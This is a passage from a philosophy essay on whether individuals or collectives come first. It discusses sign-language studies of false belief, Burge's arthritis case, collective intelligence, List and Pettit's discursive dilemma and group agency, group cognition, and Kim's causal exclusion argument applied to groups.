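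The retest makes the study much more convincing than a single comparison between two groups. If the older signers had failed in 2001 because of something lasting, such as poor early schooling, they should have failed again two years later. Tager-Flusberg calls the study a conclusive demonstration that language plays a causal role, which seems a little strong for a study of 18 people without random assignment. The older signers who learned the new signs may also have been the ones who talked most with younger people, and she accepts that the study does not show whether vocabulary, grammar or conversation made the difference.

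Another worry is that people with little language may not understand the test. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* answers this by pointing to deaf children with delayed language, who also do badly on tasks designed to need as few words as possible. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, went further and let participants make the mistake themselves. Each participant chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four biscuits. Everyone chose the plate of four, then found that its biscuits were fake. Participants then earned a small sum if they correctly predicted which plate a newcomer would choose. A second test used a matchbox that turned out to contain a key.

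Four of the participants were homesigners, deaf adults who have never had a shared language and communicate with hearing relatives through their own gestures. The researchers compared them with first-cohort signers and with hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling.

| Group | Passed the biscuit test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
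| Hearing adults with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The samples are too small to settle much by themselves. Seven of the 18 participants passed the biscuit test, and if those seven had been distributed at random among the three groups, the chance that none was a homesigner would have been about 11%. For the matchbox test, the chance is about 33%. But everyone who failed made the same kind of mistake, predicting that the newcomer would choose what the participant knew to be correct. At least half of the hearing adults also failed each test, although they had spoken Spanish all their lives. Either language is not enough without schooling, or passing the tests requires something besides an understanding of false belief.

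The philosopher Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, takes the second possibility seriously, arguing that the scores conflict with the same people's everyday behavior. Homesigners make sure the other person is looking before they gesture, take turns, and repeat or change a gesture if it isn't understood. It is hard to see how they could do this without some sense that other people may not know what they know. The signers' stories raise a similar doubt. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* reports that first-cohort signers switched easily between characters' points of view and represented as many of them as second-cohort signers did.

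These findings can probably be reconciled if people have a practical feel for what others know long before they can reason explicitly about a mistaken belief. Some toddlers look towards the right place while giving the wrong answer aloud. Tager-Flusberg expected the Nicaraguan adults to show the same implicit understanding, but in 2011 nobody had tested them for it. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) makes a roughly similar distinction. It found that homesigners with at least 25 years of life experience could work out what another person sees, but showed limited understanding of false belief.

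The evidence favours Vygotsky's modest claim over Mead's sweeping one. Explicit reasoning about beliefs seems to depend on a shared language in which people can discuss them, and no single Nicaraguan signer supplied that language. But the first pupils came to school with minds good enough to invent a language, and homesigners do a good deal of thinking with gestures they made up. Nobody in these studies grew up without other people, so the studies cannot show what Hobbes's mushroom men could think.

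An individualist can also claim the language as an example. The children wanted to be understood, and a grammar grew out of their efforts without any of them planning it, just as Hayek's woodland path formed as many people walked through for their own purposes.

The study supports only the claim that the collective comes first in time. A second-cohort signer who moved abroad and never met another signer again would presumably still understand that people can be mistaken. An exact physical copy of her that came into existence by chance would also choose the right picture, even though it had learned nothing from anybody. Her community explains how she acquired the ability, but she can apparently have it without them.

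### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge's argument is about constitutive priority, so it does not depend on how anyone learned anything. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), he imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, for example that it is in his wrists and that it is painful. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is a disease of the joints, so he cannot have it there, and the man accepts the correction.

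Burge then changes only the community. The man has the same body, brain, sensations and personal history, so long as these are described without reference to what words mean. In this second community, doctors and everyone else use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, including the one in his thigh, so he makes no mistake when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh". Burge argues that the man isn't thinking about arthritis, since nobody around him has that concept. Philosophers sometimes call the wider class of ailments "tharthritis".

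The man in the first community has a false belief about arthritis, and the man in the second has a true belief about tharthritis. The two men are internally identical, so what a person believes is not fixed by his internal states alone. If Burge is right, beliefs are like the authorship of the El Greco, which a perfect copy of the canvas does not share. He called the view he was attacking, that a person's internal states fix what he thinks, "individualism". This differs from both ontological and methodological individualism.

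Burge anticipated the objection that the first man believed all along that he had tharthritis and was wrong only in thinking it was called "arthritis". He pointed out that people in the man's position, once the doctor has corrected them, usually say that they were wrong about their illness, not that they meant something else by the word. The man was worried about his leg, and he need not have been thinking about language.

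Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Brian Loar focused on what explains behaviour. Both men feel the same pain, go to the doctor and say the same sentence. If psychology should explain behaviour, it seems to need a kind of content that the two men share, often called narrow content. Defenders of Burge answer that ordinary explanations rarely use it. People say that the man went to the doctor because he thought his arthritis was spreading, and nobody has found a good way to state the narrow content in other words. The dispute remains open, but many philosophers now accept that at least some thoughts depend on the community in the way Burge described.

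The man defers to his doctor, who can also be wrong and defer to a specialist. The practice they all rely on consists of what people say and whom they accept correction from. The community's usage therefore depends on its members, just as their thoughts depend on it. Ontological priority requires one-way dependence, so this mutual dependence rules it out. The example does not undermine ontological individualism, since the usage consists of what other people do.

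Burge's case also shows only that the community affects *which* thought the man has, not that he needs a community to have thoughts at all. Holists who want that stronger conclusion usually argue from the fact that a thought can be right or wrong. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), considered someone continuing a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Her steps so far fit any number of rules, including some that change the series after 1,000. If whatever seems right to her is right, she has no rule to break. Some readers concluded that only a community can supply the standard for whether she is right.

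Pettit's holism rests on an argument of this type. He thinks that people hold themselves to a standard by treating disagreement, with one another or with their own earlier judgements, as a sign that something has gone wrong. The obvious objection is that a person alone on an island could correct herself using only her own earlier judgements. She might sort berries into safe and unsafe, fall ill, and decide that she had put one in the wrong pile. Pettit can accept that she would have some thoughts, but say that thoughts whose content others can know and check require other people. This is the best argument for giving society constitutive priority over minds like ours. It requires giving up the claim that every possible thinker needs a society. No experiment on sign language could confirm or refute it, because it concerns what makes a thought right or wrong.

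### Are individuals collectives too?

The most recent argument questions the contrast between individuals and collectives. In their position paper, Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023), in *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, object to the standard view that individual intelligence is the normal kind and collective intelligence a special one. They call their case an argument by elimination, and it has roughly three steps:

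1. Animal groups show that collective intelligence requires only a group of individuals and some way for them to interact, so that the group organises itself and behaves in ways that benefit it.
2. Bodies, brains, small human groups and whole cultures meet the same requirements, and the interactions among their parts best explain the intelligent things they do.
3. If that is true at every level, there is nothing left for "individual intelligence" to refer to.

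Brains are the important case because most people would name a brain as the clearest example of an individual intelligence. Falandays and colleagues point out that a developing brain produces too many connections between neurons and then loses many of them as the neurons compete for input. In the adult brain, regions form temporary groups for a task, with no central part assigning the work. They also describe an experiment in which Kagan and others grew rodent and human brain cells on a grid of electrodes and linked them to the video game Pong. The cells' signals moved the paddle, and play improved within five minutes, although nobody had designed a circuit for the game.

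Some researchers conclude that individuals and collectives differ in degree, depending on how much their parts need one another. Slime moulds are near the middle of this scale. Their cells feed and reproduce separately while food lasts. When it runs out, they gather into a slug that crawls towards light. The alga *Volvox carteri* is closer to the individual end. It forms a hollow ball of about 2,000 body cells and 16 reproductive cells, and the body cells can no longer live on their own. An ant colony is also somewhere on the scale, and a human brain is at the individual end.

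In *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, Watson and Levin (2023) reach a similar position from evolution. They say that all individuals are collectives "made of parts that used to be individuals themselves". Animals descend from single-celled organisms, and parts of each animal cell descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They add that intelligence lies in the connections between parts, since no neuron in a clever brain is clever. An intelligence belongs to a collective only if it comes from the right relations between the members, not from how intelligent each member is.

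One of Watson and Levin's examples is the tube in a newt's kidney. About eight cells normally form its wall. When experimenters made the cells much larger, fewer of them built a tube of the same width, and when the cells were very large, a single cell bent round on itself to form the tube. William James took intelligence to mean reaching the same result by a different route, so Watson and Levin count this as a simple case of it. They also say that the more intelligent a collective is, the less it looks like one, which would explain why people see a swarm as many animals and a dog as one. They call the framework that unites these cases speculative.

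The third step of the elimination argument is the weak one. A car moves because its engine, axles and wheels act on each other, but the car still travels at 60 miles an hour. Similarly, neurons can explain how a woman solves a crossword, and she is still the one who solved it. The argument would succeed only if an individual could not have interacting parts, and few people have thought that about human beings. Falandays and colleagues partly accept this. They say that their claim is pragmatic, not a strong metaphysical one, and that they have "no qualms" about speaking of individual intelligence where it is useful. On that reading, they recommend using the same models for brains, swarms and societies, and the test is whether researchers who do so learn anything new.

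This argument makes the parts prior to the whole, because the whole is composed of them. Neurons are prior to the person in the way that rope is prior to a knot. If the same reasoning applies at every level, people are prior to the societies they form, which is the opposite of the view that society comes first. In Watson and Levin's history, the parts also came first in time, because single cells existed before animals.

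The best reply is that the parts can also depend on the whole. A body cell of *Volvox* helps make up the colony, but it cannot survive outside it. Falandays and colleagues say that collectives shape their parts in this way, and that human culture has shaped how individual people learn. The continuum gives no reason to assume that people depend on society as those cells depend on the colony, since it also includes slime moulds, whose cells can live either alone or together. Placing people on it requires evidence about people. The case of the Nicaraguan homesigners, who have families and jobs but no shared language, suggests that people belong somewhere between *Volvox* cells and slime moulds.

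The argument does weaken one version of individualism. Watkins wanted social explanations to reach "rock-bottom" at individual people, but if people are collectives of cells, they are not the bottom. Weber's reason for stopping at people still holds, because it concerned their motives and he never claimed that they were the smallest parts. A complete record of a depositor's neurons would probably make it harder to see why she joined the queue.

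## Group agents made only of individuals

A person consists of cells and is still an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit hold a similar view of some groups. In their view, a court or a company consists only of people and their relations, yet it can be a group agent that acts on beliefs and goals of its own. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and intentions to groups, but that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations.

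In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues against Anthony Quinton's 1970s view that talk of a group's beliefs merely summarises its members' beliefs. On Quinton's view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws just means that all or most industrial workers are. If that were true of every group, there would be no reason to count a group in addition to its members. But if a group's belief is neither a summary of its members' beliefs nor the product of a group spirit, Pettit has to explain where it comes from.

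### Three judges and a contract

His explanation starts from a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
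| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority opinions contradict one another. Most judges think there was a valid contract, most think the defendant broke it, and most think he isn't liable, even though the law makes him liable if he broke a valid contract. The court finds him not liable if the judges vote directly on liability, but liable if they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results.

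Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons from shared grounds, with or without a legal doctrine. The three majority opinions are jointly inconsistent, so a court that wants consistent views on every question must contradict most of its judges on at least one. It can find the defendant liable, or it can find him not liable and record that there was no contract or no breach.

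In another of Pettit's examples, a group contradicts all its members. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that it is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks that a different one of these conditions fails and the other two hold. Every condition therefore gets two votes out of three, but all three workers oppose buying the guard. If the company decides by voting on each condition, it will buy a guard that none of its owners thinks it should buy.

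Pettit argues that a group can't avoid the trouble by voting only on what to do and never on reasons, because its past decisions become premises anyway. Suppose a political party has three members. In March, A and B vote not to raise taxes, and in June, A and C vote to spend more on defence. In September, B and C want to spend more on everything else too. Each member's own budget adds up, since A would pay for defence by cutting other spending, B would cut defence, and C would raise taxes. But if the party follows every vote, it will promise to spend more on everything without raising more money. Pettit thinks a party that did this regularly would become a laughing-stock, and that any group with a lasting purpose has to let its earlier commitments limit its later ones. He calls this "collectivizing reason".

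### Why a better voting rule does not help

Majority voting might seem to be the culprit. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is much more general. They considered any rule that takes the members' judgments on some connected propositions and returns a judgment for the group on each. The propositions include at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". Each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from what he or she accepts). The group's judgments should have the same three features. The rule itself has to meet three conditions:

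- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments that have those features.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit's theorem is that no rule for two or more people meets all these requirements.

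The example of the three judges shows why. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "the defendant broke it". A and B accept P, A and C accept Q, and B and C accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. Each of these propositions has two supporters, so the rule must accept all of them or reject all of them. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself by holding P, Q and "not both P and Q". If it rejects them, completeness requires the court to accept "not P", "not Q" and "both P and Q", which is also a contradiction.

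The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so changing the threshold for acceptance won't help. The proof is shorter when the group has an even number of members. If half accept P and half reject it, P and "not P" have equal support, so under the rule the group must accept both or neither.

A group that wants consistent views therefore has to give something up. List and Pettit discuss four practical ways of doing so.

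| What the group gives up | How it then decides | What happens to the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members talk until their views line up along a single left-to-right scale | If they succeed, the majority agrees with the middle judge on everything, so its views are consistent |
| Anonymity | One member has authority to decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict | A presiding judge's views become the court's |
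| Systematicity | Members vote on some propositions and deduce the others | If the premises come first, the defendant is liable |
| Completeness | The group accepts only what a very large majority supports | With three connected questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so the court decides nothing |

List and Pettit later argued that giving up systematicity is usually best. But it is hard to decide which propositions count as premises. As they noted in 2002, one person's conclusion may be another person's premise. Someone who is certain that the defendant did nothing wrong may therefore doubt that there was a breach. Logic doesn't determine which propositions are the premises, so the members have to agree on them or someone has to impose them.

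### From a consistent verdict to an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit define an agent as anything that has states representing how things are, has states specifying how it wants things to be, and can act on its surroundings when the two don't match. They argue that a well-organised group can meet all three conditions.

They also explain how a group can be partly independent of its members even though the members fix all its attitudes. Suppose the court votes on premises, and judge B had rejected the contract as well as the breach. The judges would still be split two to one against liability, but only A would accept the contract, so the court's verdict would change from liable to not liable. The judges' views on liability alone therefore don't determine the verdict, but all their judgments together with the procedure do. List and Pettit call this holistic supervenience, because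 the members' whole sets of judgments determine the group's whole set, but not one proposition at a time. This is compatible with ontological individualism.

Pettit admits that a group agent is odd. It has no senses or memory apart from its members', it forms all-or-nothing judgments whereas animals have degrees of belief, and it usually has views only on matters that concern its purpose. But he thinks that anything that reliably behaves like a subject with beliefs and intentions is one, unless there is reason to think the appearance is misleading. He replies to the charge that he counts the same minds twice by saying that a company cannot exist without its workers but can hold views that they all reject.

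Critics have mostly challenged the inference that a group controls its view because that view differs from its members' views. Raimo Tuomela, in his review of *Group Agency* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, points out that the members, or at least some individuals, choose the decision procedure. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, adds that individuals can control the result even after the procedure is in place, by choosing which propositions the group votes on and by misreporting what they think.

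The contract case shows how easy this can be. Judge B accepts the contract but thinks there was no breach, so he believes the defendant is not liable. If he votes honestly on the premises, the court will find the defendant liable. But if he pretends to doubt the contract, only A will support it, and the court will reach the verdict B thinks is right. Anyone who explained that verdict by the court's own reasoning would miss B's lie. Moen thinks manipulation of this kind is almost always possible, and that we should not attribute a mind to a group if its members' beliefs and aims explain what it does. He allows that talking about group agents may be a useful fiction, as when scholars of international relations model a state as a single actor.

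This objection is strong for groups whose members vote strategically, but weaker for groups whose members follow the procedure honestly. If nobody lied, the fact that B *could* have lied does not explain the verdict.

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, raises an objection that applies to honest members too. He asks why they go along with the group's decision. Each worker-owner thinks buying the guard is a mistake, but the company can buy it only if they hand over the money. If they do so for no reason of their own, they act against their own judgment, and Pettit has to explain why sensible people would take part. If they do so because each intends to abide by the procedure, their intentions explain the purchase, and the company is less distinct from its members. Roth concludes that the dilemma must be supplemented by a separate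 argument that group minds are indispensable, either to the best explanation of what groups do or to the practical reasoning of the people in them.

He seems right that the dilemma alone doesn't show that a group is an agent. Suppose a newspaper asks readers who have never met to vote on two premises. A clerk counts the votes, deduces the conclusion and prints it. Most of the readers might reject that conclusion, just as most of the judges reject the court's, but the readers don't form an agent that believes it. Nobody will act on it, and nobody will mind if next week's result contradicts it. A difference between a group's verdict and its members' opinions is therefore not sufficient for group agency. It isn't necessary either, because a crew whose members agreed about everything could still satisfy List and Pettit's three conditions.

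So the dilemma proves something about voting rules, and it also refutes Quinton's claim as a claim about every group, since the company's decision does not summarize what its owners think about the guard. The case for calling the company an agent has to come from its later conduct. It would have to act on its decision, notice when a new vote conflicts with that decision, and resolve the conflict. Because these are facts about what a group would do in various circumstances, some researchers now use causal tests to look for group agents.

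### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert gives a different account of how a belief can be the group's own, one that requires neither a vote nor an inconsistency. She begins with two people walking together. If one turns off without a word, the other can reasonably object, which would not be so if they merely happened to be walking side by side. Gilbert explains the difference by a joint commitment. Each has openly expressed readiness to walk as part of a single body, and once both have done so, neither can cancel the commitment alone. She calls people bound in this way a "plural subject".

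Gilbert treats group belief similarly. Members of a poetry group discuss a poem and settle on an interpretation. If one of them then flatly contradicts it, the others may feel entitled to rebuke her, although they would probably let her say "personally, I read it differently". On Gilbert's account, the group believes the interpretation because its members have jointly committed themselves to believing it as a body, even if none of them believes it privately.

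This fills the gap Roth found in Pettit's argument. A worker who opposes the guard may still pay for it because she owes it to the others to abide by what they decided together. The account also uses only individuals and their interactions, though Gilbert denies that a joint commitment is a sum of personal commitments, such as the intentions Bratman describes.

Some philosophers, including K. Brad Wray, doubt that the poetry group has a belief. People can't usually believe something just because it would be convenient, whereas a group can adopt a position to save time or keep the peace. Wray would say that the group *accepts* the interpretation, which is a fair description of what many committees do. This view is largely compatible with the idea of a group agent, because a company can pursue its goals by acting on what it accepts. But it suggests that a group's "beliefs" respond to evidence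 less directly than a person's do.

### Who remembers, and who worked it out

Pettit and Gilbert look at what a group believes or intends. Other researchers look at how a group handles information, which it can do without a vote or commitment. Hutchins's navigation team is their best-known example. One episode supports his view of the team as a cognitive system better than the routine position fix does.

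As the Palau was entering a harbour, its gyrocompass stopped working. Until then, the sailors could read each landmark's true bearing directly. Now they could measure its direction only relative to the ship's bow, and somebody had to convert it to a true bearing by adding the magnetic compass heading and two corrections for that compass's errors. This takes three additions for each landmark, or nine for a fix on three landmarks. Since the ship's heading is the same for all three, it is quicker to add the two corrections to the heading first (two additions) and then add the total to each measured direction (three more), which makes five.

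After a confused period, the team settled into an efficient routine that divided the arithmetic between two men. The two had thought about parts of it, but according to Hutchins neither had planned the division of labour. Each had adjusted to whatever the other handed him. Hutchins concluded that the organisation had discovered the solution before any of its members did.

An individualist can explain the new routine by the men's small adjustments, as Hayek explained the woodland path. Still, the new routine was a better method of calculation, and if one person had gradually gone from nine additions to five, a psychologist would call it learning.

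The psychologist Daniel Wegner found a similar case, which he called transactive memory. Members of a group remember who knows what, and they rely on one another to learn and recall different things. For example, a man may not know when the car insurance runs out but know that his wife does. Together they can recall more than either could alone, without both having to learn everything.

In 1991, he and two colleagues tested it on 118 people who had been dating their partners for at least three months. The researchers paired some people with their own partners and others with someone else's. Each pair studied a list of items together without communicating, and then each person wrote down what they could remember. In some pairs, the researchers had told one person to learn, for example, the items about food and the other to learn those about history. Real couples remembered more than strangers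 did when they had no such instructions, but less when they had them.

Better memories could not easily explain this, because everyone in the study belonged to a couple and the ranking reversed when the instructions changed. The real couples probably already had an unspoken division of labour, which helped them when the researchers left it alone and hindered them when the researchers imposed a different one. So how much two people remember depends on the relationship between them, but the experiment does not settle whether the couple has a memory of its own.

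### Group minds or minds that need groups

Robert Wilson's *Collective Intentionality in Non-Human Animals* distinguishes two claims that fit such results equally well. The group mind hypothesis is that groups can have minds in something like the way individual organisms do. On this view, the couple remembers when the insurance runs out. The social manifestation thesis is that individuals have some psychological properties that show up only when they belong to a certain type of group. On this view, only the wife and the husband remember, but each remembers in a way they could not without the other.

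Wilson thinks much of the older literature on group minds, including Durkheim's work, is better read as defending the social manifestation thesis. That thesis can explain a great deal because it allows a person's thinking to depend on other people while it is going on. Wilson also thinks an individual's mind sometimes extends beyond the body. He therefore challenges believers in group minds to find something that cannot be explained in terms of individuals with such socially dependent minds.

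Robert Rupert, who has criticised group cognition in a series of papers since 2005, argues that it probably does not exist. If mental states are real, they should cause something. When the sailors on the Palau fix the ship's position, each step is fully explained by somebody's perception, belief or intention, together with the physical transmission of sounds and marks. Adding that the *team* believed the ship was north of the channel explains nothing more, so Rupert concludes that we have no good reason to posit that belief.

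Huebner (2008), in *Distributing cognition*, answers that the same reasoning would also eliminate individual minds. A person's beliefs often depend on representations in smaller systems within her brain, such as those that detect edges or recognise faces. If a team's belief is superfluous because its members' states already cause the team's behaviour, the plotter's belief is superfluous too, because his subsystems' states already cause his behaviour. Most people don't draw that conclusion about the plotter, so they need another reason to draw it about the team.

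This reply shows that Rupert cannot rely merely on the fact that the parts produce everything the whole does. But he can still point out that psychological theories that ascribe beliefs to whole persons successfully predict behaviour that nobody could predict from a list of neural subsystems, while few theories of groups have a comparable record.

Huebner accepts that some talk about minds shouldn't be taken literally, however useful it is. He is sure his cat has beliefs and desires, since they explain why she paws at his face when her bowl is empty. He doesn't think grass seeds believe winter is over, although a gardener might say so to explain why it helps to put them in the freezer before planting. He argues that at least some companies and crews literally have mental states, as the cat does, and he denies that a group would have to be conscious to have them.

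Georg Theiner defends group cognition with a test from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Some properties of a whole simply add up, such as the weight of a sack of potatoes, which stays the same if someone shuffles the potatoes or swaps one for another of equal weight. Other properties depend on how the parts are organised. A couple's memory is one of these, because it gets worse when researchers pair each partner with an equally capable stranger. Theiner concludes that it is an emergent property of the couple.

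The couple's joint memory is emergent only in the weak sense, since it follows from what each partner remembers and what each expects the other to remember. Rupert could accept this, and so could someone who held Wilson's social manifestation thesis, which also makes memory depend on being with the right people. So the test shows that organisation affects how well the couple remembers, but it does not settle whether the memory belongs to the couple or to the individual partners.

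Theiner, in *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, grants that few people object to calling a group intelligent in the modest sense that it divides up work and adapts to new situations. The controversial claim is that some groups are cognitive systems in their own right, with states distinct from their members'. He supports this claim with mathematical models that apply to both brains and colonies. One family of models describes both how ants and honeybees choose a new nest and how the primate visual cortex judges the direction of motion.

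This comes closer to meeting Rupert's demand. If a researcher can predict how a colony will trade speed against accuracy from a model of the colony as a whole, the group-level description explains something that a list of the ants' movements would obscure. It doesn't follow that the colony has beliefs, because the same equation can describe a pendulum and an electrical circuit, which share a pattern of change and little else. The models support Theiner's claim that groups and brains sometimes process information in the same way. A defender of Wilson's thesis could accept that claim without agreeing that the colony has a mind.

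## Can a collective and an individual explanation both be true?

Rupert objected to group minds because the sailors' own perceptions and beliefs already account for everything the team does, so a separate team belief would explain nothing more. Jaegwon Kim made a similar objection about individual minds, with neurons in place of sailors. His reasoning does not depend on anything specific to minds, so if it is sound, it also counts against causes that social scientists routinely cite, such as an unemployment rate or a majority vote.

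### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's target was the popular view that mental properties supervene on physical ones, are not identical to them, and still cause things. List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a mental property, such as an intention to reach for a piece of fruit, causes a movement of the arm.
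2. Physical events have sufficient physical causes, so some physical property, presumably a pattern of firing neurons, is sufficient for the movement.
3. That pattern is plausibly what the intention supervenes on, but the intention is not identical to it, because other patterns could have realised the same intention.
4. If a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. This is the exclusion principle.
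5. So the intention does not cause the movement, which contradicts the first step.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states the principle more simply: an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. Philosophers often make an exception for coincidences, such as two bullets hitting a man at the same moment, but it would be strange if every deliberate movement were a coincidence of that kind.

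The same steps apply to groups. Suppose a company's nine-member board votes seven to two for a merger, and the next morning the company's lawyers sign the contract. It is natural to say that they signed because the board approved. But the directors' votes, together with the voting rule and the lawyers' habit of following it, were sufficient for the signing. The board's approval supervenes on those votes and that rule, and it is not identical to this particular pattern of votes, since other patterns would have counted as approval too. By the exclusion principle, the board's approval did not cause the signing. (The effect has to be the signing. A majority vote doesn't cause the board's approval, because under this rule the approval consists in the majority vote.)

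An individualist should hesitate to use this argument. Huebner's reply to Rupert applies here too. A director's decision supervenes on her neurons, so the same argument would move the explanation from her decision to her neurons. That is awkward for anyone who, like Weber, wants explanations to stop at people's motives.

In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), Kim also denied that the argument deprives large things of their causal powers. A ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its parts can do. The argument concerns competition between two properties of the same thing. So the board's approval competes with another property of the board, that its members voted in exactly this pattern under this rule, rather than with one director's vote. Even if Kim is right, then, the cause is still a property of the whole board.

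### Many ways to reach the same majority

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) gave the classic argument that higher-level sciences can keep their own laws. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people hoard the better coin and spend the worse one. Fodor pointed out that people have also paid each other with strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques. A physical description of every possible payment would be an endless list joined by "or", and we have no reason to expect a law of physics to contain such a list. So economics could have a law about money that does not reduce to physics, even though every payment is a physical event.

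Harold Kincaid applied this reasoning to individualism in 1986. To reduce a social law, such as one about bureaucracies, to laws about individuals, someone would have to match each social term with a description of individuals. Kincaid thought this would fail because many different arrangements of people can make up a bureaucracy, and because the same behaviour can amount to different things in different settings. For example, raising a hand can be a vote in a boardroom or a bid in an auction.

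Even a small board can reach the same result in many ways. If nine directors each vote yes or no on a merger, there are $2^9 = 512$ possible voting patterns, and 256 of them give a majority for the merger. A vote of seven to two for the merger can happen in 36 ways, even without counting differences in the directors' reasons.

Kim had a good reply to Fodor, based on jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist has tested only jadeite, her results are a poor guide to nephrite, so a supposed law about jade may not be a single law. Kim thought that nobody should expect one law to cover the things that realise a higher-level property if those things have nothing in common. If they do share a feature, that feature may explain the law.

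In all 256 patterns on the board, at least five people voted yes. An individualist can cite this common feature without mentioning any cause beyond people and what they did. The board example therefore shows that a list of names can be the wrong explanation, but not that the right one goes beyond individuals. Individualists have more trouble if the lawyers would also have signed after a shareholders' ballot or an order from an executive with the right powers. In all these cases the company had authorised the merger, and it is hard to say what that means in terms of individuals without another long list.

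Multiple realisation also does not answer the exclusion argument. Kim relied on it when he assumed that the intention and the neural pattern are distinct. Fodor and Kincaid may be right that group-level laws cannot be reduced, even if the properties in those laws cause nothing.

### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit tried to accept Kim's point about causal work and still save collective explanations. In one of their examples, someone heats water in a closed flask until it boils, and the flask cracks. A particular molecule, or a small group of them, struck the glass hard enough to break it. But the water's temperature also explains the crack, because at that temperature other molecules would almost certainly have broken the glass if those had missed.

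They call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer. A program ensures that some series of electrical events will give the right answer, although the events themselves cause the output. Similarly, the board's approval ensured that some lawyer would sign. Ms Chen happened to sign, but if she had been ill, her deputy would have.

One of Jackson and Pettit's social examples is that higher unemployment leads to more crime. People commit burglaries for their own reasons, but a rise in unemployment makes it likely that enough people, whoever they are, will be in a position where burglary looks worthwhile. Jackson and Pettit thought the two explanations give different information. The individual explanations describe how this year's crime came about, while from the collective one we learn that crime would probably have risen even if those particular burglars had stayed at home.

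Kim could accept this and keep his conclusion that the group's state is not itself a cause, since it only guarantees that something else will do the causing. Jackson and Pettit can reply that by this standard a director's decision is not a cause either, since it guarantees that some suitable pattern of neurons will move her hand. This reply puts groups and individuals in the same position, but people who think decisions themselves cause actions will want a stronger answer.

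### Causes that make the difference

List and Menzies think the exclusion principle goes wrong because it treats a sufficient condition as if it were a cause. They borrow an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else. Someone shows it a crimson target, and it pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient to make the pigeon peck, since everything crimson is red. But saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

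On their account, a cause has to make a difference to its effect. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two conditions hold:

- In every relevantly similar situation with F, there is G.
- In every relevantly similar situation without F, there is no G.

The first condition rules out causes that are too vague, and the second rules out causes that are too specific. Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 or 200 milligrams, but not at 0, 50 or 100, and a patient recovers after taking 150. "At least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first, because 100 would not have cured her, and "exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because 200 would also have cured her.

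The board's vote works the same way. Suppose Vera was one of the seven directors who voted yes, and the relevantly similar situations include all the other ways the nine directors might have voted.

| Possible cause of the signing | If present, do the lawyers always sign? | If absent, do they never sign? |
|---|---|---|
| At least three directors voted yes | No, three or four votes are too few | Yes |
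| At least five directors voted yes | Yes | Yes |
| These seven voted yes and the other two voted no | Yes | No, any five votes would have been enough |
| Vera voted yes | No, she might have had only three supporters | No, the other six votes would have been enough |

Only "a majority approved" passes the test. List and Menzies call this kind of causal relation realization-insensitive, because the effect would have been the same if different votes had made up the majority. Here the collective cause excludes the detailed individual one, which they call downwards exclusion. Kim's argument would lead people to expect the individual cause to exclude the collective one.

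On David Lewis's standard theory of what would happen in other circumstances, the first condition, "if F were present, G would be present", is automatically true whenever F and G are both actual, because no other possible situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one itself. "At least three directors voted yes" would therefore pass the test, since at least three did and the lawyers signed. To prevent this, List and Menzies also count as closest any situations that differ from the actual one only in unimportant ways. They note that Lewis allowed that some differences do not affect closeness. But the verdict can depend on which differences one decides are unimportant.

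For example, suppose the other eight directors were split four to four and nothing would have changed their minds. Vera votes yes and the lawyers sign. The relevantly similar situations now differ only in how Vera votes. Her vote meets both conditions, and so does "a majority approved", because there is a majority exactly when she votes yes. Both explanations are true, but the one that names Vera is more informative because it also explains why there was a majority.

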